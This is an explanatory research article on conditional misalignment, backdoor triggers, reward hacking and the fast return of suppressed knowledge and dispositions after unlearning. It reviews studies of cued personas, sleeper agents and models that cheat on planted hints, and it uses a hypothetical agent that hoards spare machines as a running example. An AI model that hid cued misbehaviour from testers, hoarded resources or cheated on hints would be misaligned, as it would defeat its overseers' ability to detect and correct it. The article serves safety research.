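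The standard questions may also misrepresent how well any treatment works. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* reports that lengthening the prompts was enough to substantially change the measured misalignment of two Qwen models. A system prompt like the coding cue makes the input longer as well as more like code, so length might account for part of the gap between cued and uncued answers. Length can't easily explain the fish recipes, where the cue was often just a few words.

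### Prompts that excuse the behaviour

Some developers use inoculation prompting, which means adding an instruction to the bad training examples that calls for the bad behavior. For instance, they might put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every piece of insecure code. Because the instruction already accounts for the insecure code, training is less likely to make the network malicious in general. The developers then leave the instruction out when people use the model. The risk is that the network learns to treat the instruction as a cue for bad behavior.

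Dubiński and colleagues planted a persona in GPT-4.1 by training it on 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. After training on this data without any added instruction, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when asked its name in that format. The researchers then trained ten copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of them, the persona almost disappeared when the instruction was absent, but they called themselves Hitler nearly 100% of the time when it was present.

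In copies trained without the excuse, the same instruction reduced the rate from 31% to zero. The training had therefore tied the persona to that sentence. Other sentences also brought it back, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters", although the rates varied widely between copies.

The effect on the eight general questions was much smaller. Copies trained without the excuse gave misaligned answers 11% of the time. Copies trained with it did so 6% of the time when the instruction was absent and 13% when it was present. So training with an excuse can leave a behaviour stronger when the instruction is present than training without one, but the large increase was in what the model called itself, not in its general conduct.

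Ordinary-sounding excuses can have a similar effect. In the experiment where users wanted insecure code for a class, the original tests had found almost no misalignment. When Dubiński and colleagues put the eight questions into a classroom setting, with a note that the answer would contain no intentional errors, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time and GPT-4o 0.3%.

The effect seems to depend heavily on which model wrote the training answers. The insecure code for the class came from Claude, another company's model. When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on code it had written itself, the effect disappeared.

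| Bad examples, with an excuse in training | Model trained | Misaligned with the cue, answers from another model | Misaligned with the cue, its own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code for a class | GPT-4.1 | 8.0% | 0% |
| Bad security advice for a workshop | GPT-4.1 | 11.6% | 0% |
| Deliberately wrong trivia answers | GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| Deliberately wrong trivia answers | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
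| Deliberately wrong trivia answers | Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

A plausible explanation is that a model needs very little change to fit an answer it would already write after reading the excuse. Unfamiliar text requires larger changes, and some of these may become tied to the cue. To test this, the researchers sorted wrong trivia answers into five sets, from most to least probable under the model before training. With the cue, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 0.2% of the time after training on the most probable set and 8.7% after training on the fourth, though the rate fell slightly for the fifth. Including the reasoning behind each answer in the training data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

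These exceptions matter because reward training uses a model's own attempts. Conditional misalignment might therefore be weaker there than in fine-tuning on text the model did not write, but Dubiński and colleagues did not test reward training.

Developers can also train against the cue directly. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes a repair in which researchers restore the excuse and train the model to answer as it does without the excuse. Developers must know the cue to do this, as they do when they wrote the excuse themselves.

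### How likely a test is to meet the cue

Suppose that a fraction *q* of prompts contain the cue, that a fraction *r* of the answers to those prompts go wrong, and that the model never fails otherwise. The chance that *n* randomly chosen tests show at least one failure is

$$P=1-(1-qr)^n$$

After later training, the model still fails on 0.41% of prompts that contain the cue. If one prompt in 100 contains it, a tester who tries 1,000 random prompts has about a 4% chance of seeing any failure, while users who send a million prompts after release will see about 41.

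Testers would need about 73,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If they knew the cue and put it in every prompt, they would need only about 730. Collecting more answers to the eight standard questions wouldn't help, because none of those questions contains the cue, so *q* is zero.

The calculation holds only if the model never fails without the cue. If it also failed on 0.041% of other prompts, a tenth of the rate with the cue, those prompts would produce about 406 failures in a million uses, compared with 41 from prompts with the cue. Most of the remaining misbehaviour would then appear in ordinary use, and the chance of seeing a failure in 1,000 random tests would rise to about 36%.

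A clean result is also weaker evidence about the cued prompts than about prompts overall. After 1,000 random tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the overall failure rate is below about 0.3%. But if only one prompt in 100 has the cue, a model could stay below that rate while failing on up to about 30% of the cued prompts. A model that failed on 22.3% of them, like the GPT-4o trained on the 20% mixture, would have roughly an 11% chance of passing all 1,000 tests.

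The evidence indicates that later training on 10,000 conversations removed most of GPT-4o's misalignment, even in the context where it had been strongest. Some remained, since prompts with the coding cue still produced misaligned answers, which the standard questions alone could not have ruled out. How much this matters depends on the harm each failure does. Forty-one failures in a million conversations may be tolerable if they are offensive remarks, but not if they are deleted databases.

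### Planted triggers and agent tasks

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave in response to a trigger and found that the behaviour could survive standard safety training. Later research has examined how triggers work inside a network, as well as conditional behaviour that nobody deliberately trained. Lasnier and colleagues (2026), whose work Dubiński and colleagues review, found that triggers for switching language acted largely through parts of the network that already controlled the language of the model's answers. If other triggers work in the same way, developers can't expect to find a separate component to remove.

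*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues, describes the unplanned case most relevant to agents. Models learned to cheat in the kind of reward training that Anthropic uses for products such as Claude, and became more broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but according to Dubiński and colleagues, up to 70% of it remained when the models were tested as agents.

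That is a far larger remainder than 0.41%, although the two figures come from different models and measure different things. One possible reason is that the agent tasks were less like the conditions of the repair. Answering a question inside a Python string is a lot like answering it in a conversation, while running a long task with software tools is not. The agent study also had no artificial trigger, since the type of task was enough to separate good behaviour from bad.

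MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that excusing the cheating during reward training reduced the resulting misalignment by 75 to 90%. They did not restore the excuse in their tests, so those figures don't measure how the models would behave with it.

Unlike most testers, the developers of the agent with the spare machines have a good idea where the value came from. They can give the retrained agent the old, crowded cluster's status messages together with a job that won't grow, and see whether it keeps machines it doesn't need. They can also include such jobs in the training itself, so that the status messages no longer predict when the agent should return its machines. Both measures depend on identifying the right cue. If the agent instead learned to hoard in response to tight deadlines, which were common on the crowded cluster, it could pass every test with the old status messages and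 still hoard when a deadline is close.

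## Why suppressed material returns after little training

Suppose the developers find the right cues, and the agent now returns the machines it doesn't need, regardless of the status messages or how close the deadline is. The company will probably train it again at some point, for new software or new kinds of job. The hoarding could then return after far less training than the agent originally needed to learn it.

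Most of the detailed experiments on the return of suppressed material again deal with knowledge and skills. These are easier to study than values because answers are right or wrong and researchers can control what a network has seen.

### Fast compared with what?

A quick recovery proves little by itself, because any network can learn easy material in a few steps. Researchers therefore give the suppressed network and its oracle model identical further training, and count the steps *T* that each needs to reach a chosen score. The suppressed network shows a residue only if

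$$T_{\text{suppressed}}<T_{\text{oracle}}$$

If both get there in 6 steps, the material was simply easy. If the oracle needs 48, the suppressed network had a head start.

The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the Anamnesis Index, which divides the suppressed network's relearning time by the oracle's. A value near 1 indicates effective unlearning, and a much lower value means that information remains. *UNO* (2025) makes a similar comparison for image generators. It trains the unlearned network and its oracle on 20 forgotten examples for 50 steps, then compares how often each produces the forgotten kind of image. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) proposes a measure that tracks the network's weights as well as its scores during relearning.

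### A network with two weights

The smallest network that shows the effect has two weights, *a* and *b*, and its output is their product. The output should be 1, and the loss, which measures the error, is half the squared difference:

$$L=\tfrac{1}{2}(1-ab)^2$$

At each step, training moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to how strongly the loss depends on that weight. With a step size of 0.1, the updates are

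$$a\leftarrow a+0.1\,(1-ab)\,b,\qquad b\leftarrow b+0.1\,(1-ab)\,a$$

Suppose a trained network has both weights, *a* and *b*, at 1, and a developer suppresses its output by setting only *a* to 0. A fresh network that never learned the task starts with both weights at 0.01. The suppressed network outputs 0 and the fresh one outputs 0.0001, so testing outputs would, if anything, show less of the learned behavior in the suppressed network.

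| Step | Suppressed: *a* | Suppressed: *b* | Suppressed: output | Fresh: *a* and *b* | Fresh: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.00010 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.000 | 0.100 | 0.0110 | 0.00012 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 1.009 | 0.192 | 0.0121 | 0.00015 |
| 3 | 0.272 | 1.024 | 0.278 | 0.0133 | 0.00018 |
| 6 | 0.472 | 1.089 | 0.514 | 0.0177 | 0.00031 |
| 48 | 0.794 | 1.259 | 1.000 | 0.714 | 0.509 |

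The suppressed network passes 0.5 at step 6 and the fresh network at step 48. The update for *a* is proportional to *b*, which is 1 in the suppressed network and 0.01 in the fresh one. The first step therefore moves *a* by 0.1 in the suppressed network but by only 0.001 in the fresh one, although the error is almost the same. The surviving weight gives the suppressed weight larger updates. In the fresh network both weights start at 0.01 and grow by at most 10% a step, so they need at least about 45 steps to reach 0.71, where their product is about 0.5.

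The apparent size of the suppressed network's advantage depends on the target and the comparison network. With a target of 0.5, the suppressed network needs 6 steps and the comparison network needs 48, a ratio of about 0.13. With a target of 0.95, they need 18 and 62 steps, and the ratio rises to 0.29, although the suppressed network is still more than 40 steps ahead. If the comparison network's weights had started at 0.1, it would have passed 0.5 after 24 steps. A relearning time therefore means little unless the researchers also report the target and the comparison network's time.

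### Matching an oracle's answers

An arithmetic example can't show that large networks behave this way. The most direct test is Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean and English, which gave suppression the best possible chance of working by training a network to imitate the oracle itself. Developers normally have no oracle to imitate. If they had one, they could use it and skip the unlearning.

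The language model had about 100 million weights and trained on two billion tokens, half English and half Korean. Its oracle trained on only the English half. A separate experiment trained a model with about 300 million weights on the four operations of arithmetic, using equations and word problems. Its oracle learned only addition and subtraction, with extra English text in place of multiplication and division.

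Lee and colleagues then trained each full model to match its oracle's next-token probabilities on both the unwanted material and the rest. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' predictions fell almost to zero. They also trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the same oracle in the same way.

The researchers then trained all three networks (the full model after its imitation training, the fresh imitator and the oracle) on the unwanted material for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens in the Korean case. Because a badly chosen step size can make any network look slow to relearn, they tried ten step sizes, from 0.000001 to 0.001, and kept the best result at each check.

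The model that had once known Korean relearned it much faster than the oracle or the fresh imitator learned it, and the same was true of the model that had known multiplication and division. This held at every learning rate, and also when comparing each model's best results. The fresh imitator learned the material at close to the oracle's speed, and researchers have since used that result to develop removal methods that distil a network into a fresh or partly randomised one.

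The old model's head start must have come from the weights it had before imitation training, rather than from exposure to Korean text during that training. The fresh imitator saw the same text with the same target probabilities and gained no comparable advantage.

A little calculus explains why agreement in outputs can't settle the matter. For a network with a single output *f* and target 1, one small training step of size η changes the output by approximately

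$$\Delta f\approx\eta\,(1-f)\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2$$

where the last factor is the sum of the squared slopes of the output with respect to each weight. In the two-weight network this factor is *a*² + *b*². It is 1 for the suppressed network and 0.0002 for the fresh one. Their outputs differ by one ten-thousandth, while their initial speeds of learning differ by a factor of about 5,000. Two networks can even agree exactly, as they would with *a* at 0 in both and *b* at 1 in one and 0.01 in the other, and still relearn at very different speeds. A comparison of outputs tells a tester where each network stands, and gives no information about the slopes.

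Unlearning methods still mostly target outputs. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for unlearning in AI agents, methods that change the weights rely on the assumption that answers to held-out questions are enough to show what knowledge remains. Lee and colleagues' experiment contradicts that assumption even in the case most favourable to it.

Ordinary unlearning falls well short of that case. In the arithmetic experiment, a method that pushes a network towards uniform guessing cut its accuracy on multiplication and division from about 87% to 1.3% in ten updates of the weights. Those ten updates are unlikely to have removed everything the network had learned about arithmetic over a thousand updates, and it again relearned quickly.

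Both models are far smaller than current systems, and half of the language model's training text was in the language that the researchers later suppressed. A value that a network learned from a small part of its training might leave less behind. But even in small models, one clear case of near-perfect agreement followed by fast relearning is enough to show that agreement doesn't prove removal.

### How training on some facts brought back others

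Two studies from 2024, neither of which needed an oracle, had already made researchers suspicious of unlearning. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) objected that studies usually reported relearning times without a reliable baseline. They retrained an unlearned model on some of the suppressed facts, then tested it on other suppressed facts that nobody could infer from the first set.

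Their definition of removal is strict. Take the question whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should not differ in any predictable way from the weights that developers would get with 1948. Formally, the mutual information between the unlearned weights *U*(θ) and the answer *Y* should be zero:

$$I\big(U(\theta);Y\big)=0$$

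No one can compute this directly for a large model, so researchers must instead test whether retraining on some of the suppressed facts also restores the others. Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B and tested several bodies of knowledge, including the years of twentieth-century events and weapons-related facts. They tried three methods of suppressing each: gradient ascent balanced by ordinary training, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which scrambles the network's activations in certain layers when it processes unwanted text. In each test, they then retrained the model on 628 of the facts, as multiple-choice questions, and tested it on 157 others.

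They divided the unlearned model's accuracy after this retraining by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pre-training, the result was at least 88% with every method, as long as the unlearning had not seriously harmed other abilities. Most of the knowledge was therefore still there, although the ratio slightly overstates the recovery because a guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. If the original model answered 80% correctly, a ratio of 88% would mean that the unlearned model had regained about 83% of the original's accuracy above chance.

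Stronger unlearning did little to prevent recovery. When Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until the model's accuracy on material it should have kept fell to 25%, retraining still recovered the suppressed years. They also tried a model whose developers had used a method that makes fine-tuning difficult. After they searched widely over step sizes and training lengths, the retrained model was as accurate as the fine-tuned original. A slow recovery can therefore be as misleading as a fast one if the tester tries only one way of training.

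Adding one weight to the two-weight network shows how a fact could return without any training on it. Let the outputs for two facts be *ab*₁ and *ab*₂, which share the weight *a*. Suppression sets *a* to 0 and leaves *b*₁ and *b*₂ at 1. Six steps of training on the first fact alone bring its output to 0.51, and the second fact's output rises to 0.47 because *a* has recovered. With more training on the first fact, the second fact's output settles at about 0.79. In a fresh network with all three weights starting at 0.01, 48 steps on the first fact also bring its output to 0.51, but the second fact's output reaches only 0.007.

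Deeb and Roger found an exception when they fine-tuned the model on invented birthdays and then suppressed them. The recovery rate stayed high with RMU, but it was below 35% with gradient ascent and with training on wrong answers. Complete removal would give a similarly low rate. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, which would be a recovery rate of about 31% if the original model answered almost everything correctly. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes rather superficial changes that are easy to reverse, but they had only one dataset of this kind.

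In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) showed that retraining can restore suppressed material even when the retraining text contains nothing objectionable. They trained a small model on material about ten fictitious authors, suppressed it with gradient ascent, and retrained the model on questions about the authors' other books. When asked for another title by one author, the model gave "Tensor Law" after unlearning, but returned to its original, correct answer, "Le Petit Sultan", after retraining on text that never mentioned that title. Recovery succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning and became harder with more unlearning. This may be why the birthdays in Deeb and Roger's study were so hard to recover, though the two studies also used different models and methods.

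Hu and colleagues also restored answers about weapons-related biology by retraining models on general articles from public sources. In one version, a judge model rated Zephyr-7B's answers 5.92 out of 10 before unlearning by gradient ascent, 1.67 after it and 5.2 after retraining. These scores are weaker evidence than the book titles because relevant, well-written answers score higher. Unlearning had left the model writing fragments, so part of the rise could reflect a return to fluent text.

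A simpler experiment shows what retraining text must have in common with suppressed material to bring it back. Hu and colleagues trained a model to memorise lists of first names in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then suppressed the pair completely. They retrained the model on various texts without the word "Mark" and counted how often the pair came back.

| Retraining text | Answers with the suppressed pair |
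|---|---|
| English text ending in "Anthony" | 100% |
| English women's names | 20% |
| Japanese text ending in "Anthony" | 9% |
| Gibberish | 9% |
| None | 0% |

Unlearning had made both names less likely without breaking the link between them, so training that revived "Anthony" also revived "Mark". Recovery was more likely when the link was stronger. After 17 steps of retraining, the pair came back every time if it had appeared seven times in the lists, 23% of the time if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once.

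The Japanese text included the name but had less effect than a list of English women's names, so the form of the text seems to matter as well as its content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that syntax, the way sentences are put together, is a hidden cause of such recoveries.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It distinguishes how often a network expresses the suppressed knowledge from what it says when it does. Unlearning may lower the frequency but leave the answers intact, much as safety training can make a bad opening to an answer rare without changing what follows it. Training on related text can then raise the frequency again if it affects the same weights. The explanation covers only knowledge acquired through fine-tuning, the kind for which Deeb and Roger found the least recovery.

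### A shared mechanism of suppression

If unlearning works by adding something that blocks the unwanted material, then a little training could remove the block and bring all of the material back at once. Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*. They call the block a context-dependent inhibitor, which suppresses a response when the input resembles the forget set. The shared weight *a* in the example with two facts behaves like such an inhibitor. Setting it to 0 blocks both facts, and training on either one unblocks both.

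If this is right, separate inhibitors should limit the damage. Layered unlearning tries to create them by dividing the forget set into parts, say A, B and C, and working in stages:

1. The developers suppress A while training the network to keep B and C.
2. They suppress A and B while training it to keep C.
3. They suppress all three.

At the first stage, the network has to learn a block that covers only A, because it still has to perform well on B and C. Later training on C may remove the block that covers all three parts, but should leave A's own block in place.

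Qian and colleagues first tried this on a very small transformer, the type of network behind language models, with one layer and a vocabulary of three symbols, *a*, *b* and *r*. It learned that *r* usually follows *a* and *b*, and predicted what comes after each with an accuracy of 0.91. Unlearning reduced both accuracies to about 0.33, the level of random guessing. When they then retrained the network only on what follows *b*, its accuracy on *a* rose from 0.33 to 0.76. After layered unlearning, the same retraining raised it only from 0.34 to 0.51.

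Retraining on *a* and testing on *b* gave similar results, with a gain of 0.44 after standard unlearning and 0.20 after layered unlearning. Extra unlearning alone should not have protected *b*, which went through only one stage of unlearning, while *a* went through two.

Almost all of the resistance carried over when the layered network's attention parts, which control how it combines information from different positions, were moved into the ordinary unlearned network. Moving the parts that read in and write out symbols didn't have this effect. This suggests that the difference lies mostly in the attention parts, but it doesn't show that an inhibitor is at work.

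On Zephyr-7B, a full-sized language model, the protection mostly worked in one direction. The next table shows its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about weapons-related knowledge after unlearning with RMU and then retraining on one part of the forget set. Random guessing would give 25%.

| Unlearning | Retraining material | Retrained on C, tested on A | Retrained on A, tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
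| Standard | Questions | 43% | 45% |
| Layered | Questions | 26% | 50% |
| Standard | Ordinary text | 50% | 49% |
| Layered | Ordinary text | 36% | 54% |

Part A was well protected against retraining on C when the retraining used questions, but retraining on ordinary text got past much of that protection. The layers gave part C no added protection, and it came back slightly more strongly than with standard unlearning. Qian and colleagues' account predicts this difference between A and C because C has only the general block, but the extra unlearning that A received could also explain it. Shared inhibitors probably account for part of the quick recovery, and the remaining gains suggest that the layers still overlap or that retraining can work around them.

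### When ordinary training does the same

In all of these tests, researchers deliberately chose training related to the suppressed material. Lee and colleagues say they assumed a much stronger adversary than comparable studies do. A company that suppresses a model's Korean, keeps the weights private and never trains it on Korean again could reasonably object that it can learn nothing about its own risk from a test that uses millions of tokens of Korean text.

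The objection fails for models whose weights anyone can download, or that customers can fine-tune, because the developer no longer controls further training. The objection is fair for a private model, and the answer depends on whether training for an unrelated purpose can also undo the suppression.

Suppressed material can sometimes return after a model is trained on unrelated tasks. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025), researchers suppressed weapons-related knowledge in Zephyr-7B with RMU or with NPO, a relative of gradient ascent. They then fine-tuned the model on school mathematics or on sorting news stories by topic. In both cases, the unlearning lost its effect as the fine-tuning went on.

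Suppressed material can return even when the later training is meant to remove other knowledge. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to suppress first biology, then chemistry, then physics in a Llama model. Accuracy on biology questions fell from 64.0% to 36.3% after the first stage, but rose to 41.1% after the chemistry stage and 44.7% after the physics stage, regaining about 30% of the loss. In most layers, the changes that suppressed chemistry pointed partly in the opposite direction to those that suppressed biology. Wu and colleagues interpreted the rise as recovery, but the test had no oracle, so some of the rise might reflect a general improvement at science quizzes.

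*Beyond Forgetting* (2026), by contrast, reports that fine-tuning on unrelated samples did not restore the suppressed knowledge, while a few samples from the forget set, or related ones, restored it fully. Gibberish also had only a small effect in the experiment with names. Qian and colleagues did not test harmless fine-tuning. They suspect that layered unlearning brings the effect of related data closer to that of unrelated data.

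These findings may be compatible. The unrelated fine-tuning that undid the unlearning ran for several passes through a whole dataset, while *Beyond Forgetting* used small numbers of samples, and the unlearning methods also differed. The word "unrelated" may also be too loose. If sentence structure matters as much as *Rethinking Benign Relearning* suggests, training on chemistry questions could help restore biology knowledge simply because both are multiple-choice quizzes. A developer can't assume that a suppression will survive later training just because the topics differ, but the evidence doesn't show that every round of fine-tuning will undo it. The developer can check by running the planned training on a copy of the model and repeating the tests.

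The objection is weaker for the agent with the spare machines, because it can relearn hoarding without anyone attacking it. Keeping a reserve is rewarded in any crowded cluster where jobs grow halfway through. Suppose, as in the earlier made-up example, that fifty such jobs are enough to bring the hoarding back. If 0.5% of the 10,000 jobs in the company's next training set come from crowded clusters, the set contains fifty of them.

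## Whether values return in the same way as knowledge

The developers of the agent with the spare machines want to get rid of a tendency, whereas most of the evidence on relearning concerns languages, dates and quiz answers. To apply that evidence to the agent, they would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. Common ways of suppressing knowledge change a network's answers but leave much of the knowledge in the weights.
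2. Training puts values into the same weights, and developers suppress them by the same means.
3. So a suppressed value also stays in the weights.
4. Whatever stays in the weights comes back after little training.
5. Sooner or later, the network will get that training.

The claim about knowledge is well supported for material from pre-training. It is weaker for Deeb and Roger's invented birthdays, which a model had learned in fine-tuning, and the agent's hoarding was also learned late in training. Values and knowledge share the same weights, but a network may store a value in a far more compact form than a body of facts, which affects how much can be concluded from a value's quick return.

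### Why a quick return proves less for a value

Deeb and Roger tested their models on 157 facts, each with four possible answers. That is up to two bits of information per fact, or 314 bits in total. A network can't recover that much by chance, so it must have stored most of it all along.

A disposition may take much less information to store than factual knowledge does. The agent already knows how to claim machines, hold them and return them, and it needs all of these abilities for its work. Its hoarding could depend on little more than a setting that favours holding over returning. A few dozen examples might change that setting in an agent that had never hoarded. So if the hoarding returns within fifty jobs, the developers can't tell whether the old value survived or whether any similar agent would have learned it as quickly. They need an oracle model for comparison even more than researchers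 who study facts do.

A more detailed value would be harder to teach from scratch. If the agent once again gave idle machines and late jobs the same relative weight as before, even for kinds of work absent from the new training, that would probably not be a coincidence.

### Traces of earlier dispositions

Some of the clearest evidence that removal leaves a residue comes from backdoors, which are planted behaviours that a trigger in the input sets off. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024), researchers took networks from which standard methods had apparently removed a backdoor and retrained them for five passes over 1,000 samples, only a few of which contained the trigger. The backdoor came back, although the researchers say a clean network could not learn one from so little data. But a backdoor links an arbitrary trigger to an arbitrary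 response, and a network has to store that link much as it stores a fact.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* studies dispositions, which are closer to values than knowledge is. The researchers first taught models a disposition, such as answering harmful requests safely, giving bad advice or writing positive film reviews. They then trained each model in the opposite direction until its behaviour returned to its original level, and finally taught the disposition again. Models that had trained longer in the first stage relearned the disposition faster, even though all the models started the last stage with almost the same scores.

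The researchers also measured how probable the first-stage training text was under the reversed models. In one run with the safety data, the typical probability per token was about 25% for the original model, 32% for a model trained for 128 steps before the reversal, and 35% for one trained for 1,024. Although the models behaved alike on the tests, the reversal had not removed all the effects of the first-stage training.

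That record may not be the disposition itself. The safe answers all came from another model, Qwen3-8B, so the retrained models might have kept some of its phrasing and usual topics. The last stage used the same kind of text as the first, so familiarity with the text could explain part of the faster learning. For bad advice, the probabilities were also above the original level, but they didn't rise steadily with the length of training.

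Repeated training doesn't always make a behaviour easier to bring back. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026), researchers made a Llama model unsafe and then safe again over five rounds, using the same questions with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. With each round, both the harmful training and the repair had less effect, until the model settled between safe and unsafe. The researchers measured how far the model moved, not how quickly, but the results don't fit a simple picture in which the old disposition remains intact in the weights.

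### Repairing two faulty models

He and colleagues studied removal directly, using two model organisms, which are networks that researchers train to have a known fault. One cheats by following planted hints, and the other shows emergent misalignment after training on insecure code. The researchers judged each repair by how much it initially suppressed the behaviour, whether the suppression survived further training, and whether the model kept its general abilities.

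The hints in the cheating experiment took four forms: a fragment of grading code, a data record, an expert's claim and a system note. In the training answers, the model reasoned normally, noticed the hint partway through, continued as if it had not seen it and chose the planted option. After this training, the larger of the two models, GPT-OSS-20B, followed the hint on 70.3% of the questions that it answered correctly without one.

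The researchers then tried several repairs. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate honest answers to 1,000 questions that contained hints. GRPO, a form of reward training, had the model attempt each question four times, then rewarded the true answer and penalised the planted one. Gradient ascent made the cheating answers less probable. Prefix-SFT cut cheating answers short and trained the model to continue with a fixed correction and an honest solution.

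They also developed a method of their own, PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning), to fill a gap in ordinary reward training. GRPO scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same question:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here *r*<sub>i</sub> is the reward for attempt *i*, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt earns +1 and three earn −1, it scores about +1.73 and the others about −0.58. If all four earn +1, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A partly repaired model mostly gives good answers from a fresh start, so it is rarely trained to recover from a bad one.

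PEARL supplies that practice in four steps:

1. It collects 50 answers to each question from the cheating model and keeps those that end on the planted option.
2. It cuts these answers off at random points.
3. The model under repair continues from two of these fragments, as well as answering from a fresh start.
4. The reward depends only on what the model itself has written, and the method compares attempts only with others that began from the same point.

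The idea resembles the recovery examples of Qi and colleagues, except that the model has to generate its own recovery instead of copying a prepared one.

### How far the cheating came back

He and colleagues retrained the repaired models on the original cheating examples. Separately, they trained the repaired models on 6,000 worked solutions to mathematics and coding problems, which had nothing to do with hints. The table shows how often GPT-OSS-20B followed the hint.

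| Repair | After repair | After 500 cheating examples | After 2,000 cheating examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | not reported |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

PEARL did best in every column, and its accuracy on questions without hints was 58.7%, slightly above the original model's 57.5%. Prefix-SFT also trained on half-finished cheating answers but was no more durable than ordinary fine-tuning, so training on such answers doesn't seem to be enough. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, supervised fine-tuning held up better than PEARL against 2,000 cheating examples.

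The untouched GPT-OSS-20B already followed the hint 26.1% of the time, so every repair in the table had pushed the behaviour well below its natural level. After the unrelated training, the models were still below that level, so their higher rates may only mean that the extra suppression was wearing off. The changes also involve few questions. With supervised fine-tuning, the rise from 5.9% to 11.1% was an increase of about five questions, from seven to twelve. In another evaluation, the untouched model followed the hint 32.6% of the time, which suggests that differences of a few percentage points mean little.

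The 2,000 cheating examples took most of the repaired models above 26.1%, to rates of around 35%. These results can't show either resistance or a residue, because the tables don't include a never-trained model given the same training. Such a model might also have reached 35%, or it might have needed far more training. The organism reached 70.3% from 2,000 examples, but its rate isn't a fair comparison because it was trained for many more steps. It went through its examples three times in batches of 32, or about 188 updates of the weights, while the repaired models went through theirs once in batches of 128, or about 16 updates.

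### Insecure code and the missing comparison

For the insecure-code organism, He and colleagues did retrain an untouched model on the same schedule. The organism gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time before repair. No obvious cue triggered its behaviour, so the researchers repaired it with 500 general questions with safe, helpful answers. They also tried self-recognition training, in which the model learns to pick out its own summaries. In the table below, GRPO and PEARL followed a short round of supervised fine-tuning.

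| Model | Misaligned at the start | After 2,000 insecure-code examples | After 6,000 | After 18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 1.45% | 13.31% | 19.11% | 26.52% |
| Self-recognition training | 5.23% | 14.12% | 19.92% | 25.68% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.83% | 7.21% | 10.48% | 14.82% |
| GRPO | 3.15% | 4.30% | 5.52% | 6.28% |
| PEARL | 1.02% | 1.15% | 1.42% | 1.67% |

Most of the repaired models became misaligned more slowly than the untouched one, which is the reverse of what happened with Korean. After 18,000 examples, the fine-tuned model was about as misaligned as the untouched model had been after 2,000.

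The comparison still doesn't show that the repairs removed the disposition completely. The 500 safe answers may have given the repaired models a protection that the untouched model lacked, which could hide any disposition that remained. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train an untouched model on the same safe answers before the insecure code. If a repaired model then went wrong faster than this one, it would have kept some of the disposition.

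Self-recognition training comes closer to such a test because it contains no examples of safe conduct. When retrained, the model trained this way became misaligned at almost the same pace as the untouched one, which suggests it had little or no head start. But its average alignment score before the retraining was only 63 out of 100, compared with 83 for the untouched model, so it isn't an example of successful removal.

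Training on the unrelated mathematics and coding problems changed little in this experiment. The misalignment rate fell from 3.62% to 0.88% after supervised fine-tuning, and moved by no more than 0.13 points after GRPO or PEARL. Unrelated training might pull a model back towards what it did before anyone tampered with it, which could explain the results for both organisms. The untouched model often followed the hints and rarely gave harmful answers, so this pull would mean more cheating and fewer harmful answers. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* describes a similar pull, which was stronger when the earlier training had used less varied answers.

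If this is right, the agent's developers should measure how often a comparable agent keeps machines it doesn't need before it has seen a crowded cluster. A repair that pushes the rate far below that level would be the most likely to fade.

There are two reasons for caution about PEARL's very low rates with insecure code. First, GPT-4o-mini both supplied PEARL's rewards and graded the answers. But when Qwen3-235B graded them instead, PEARL's rate after 18,000 examples was still only 0.50%, compared with 13.28% for supervised fine-tuning. Second, the eight main questions contain no coding cue, and Dubiński and colleagues needed such a cue to find most of the misalignment that remained in their models.

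### When the old incentives are still there

In these experiments, researchers had to supply examples of the old behaviour to bring it back, but an agent in reward training produces its own examples. If it occasionally keeps a spare machine and scores better for it, training will favour keeping machines, even though nobody wants to restore the old value.

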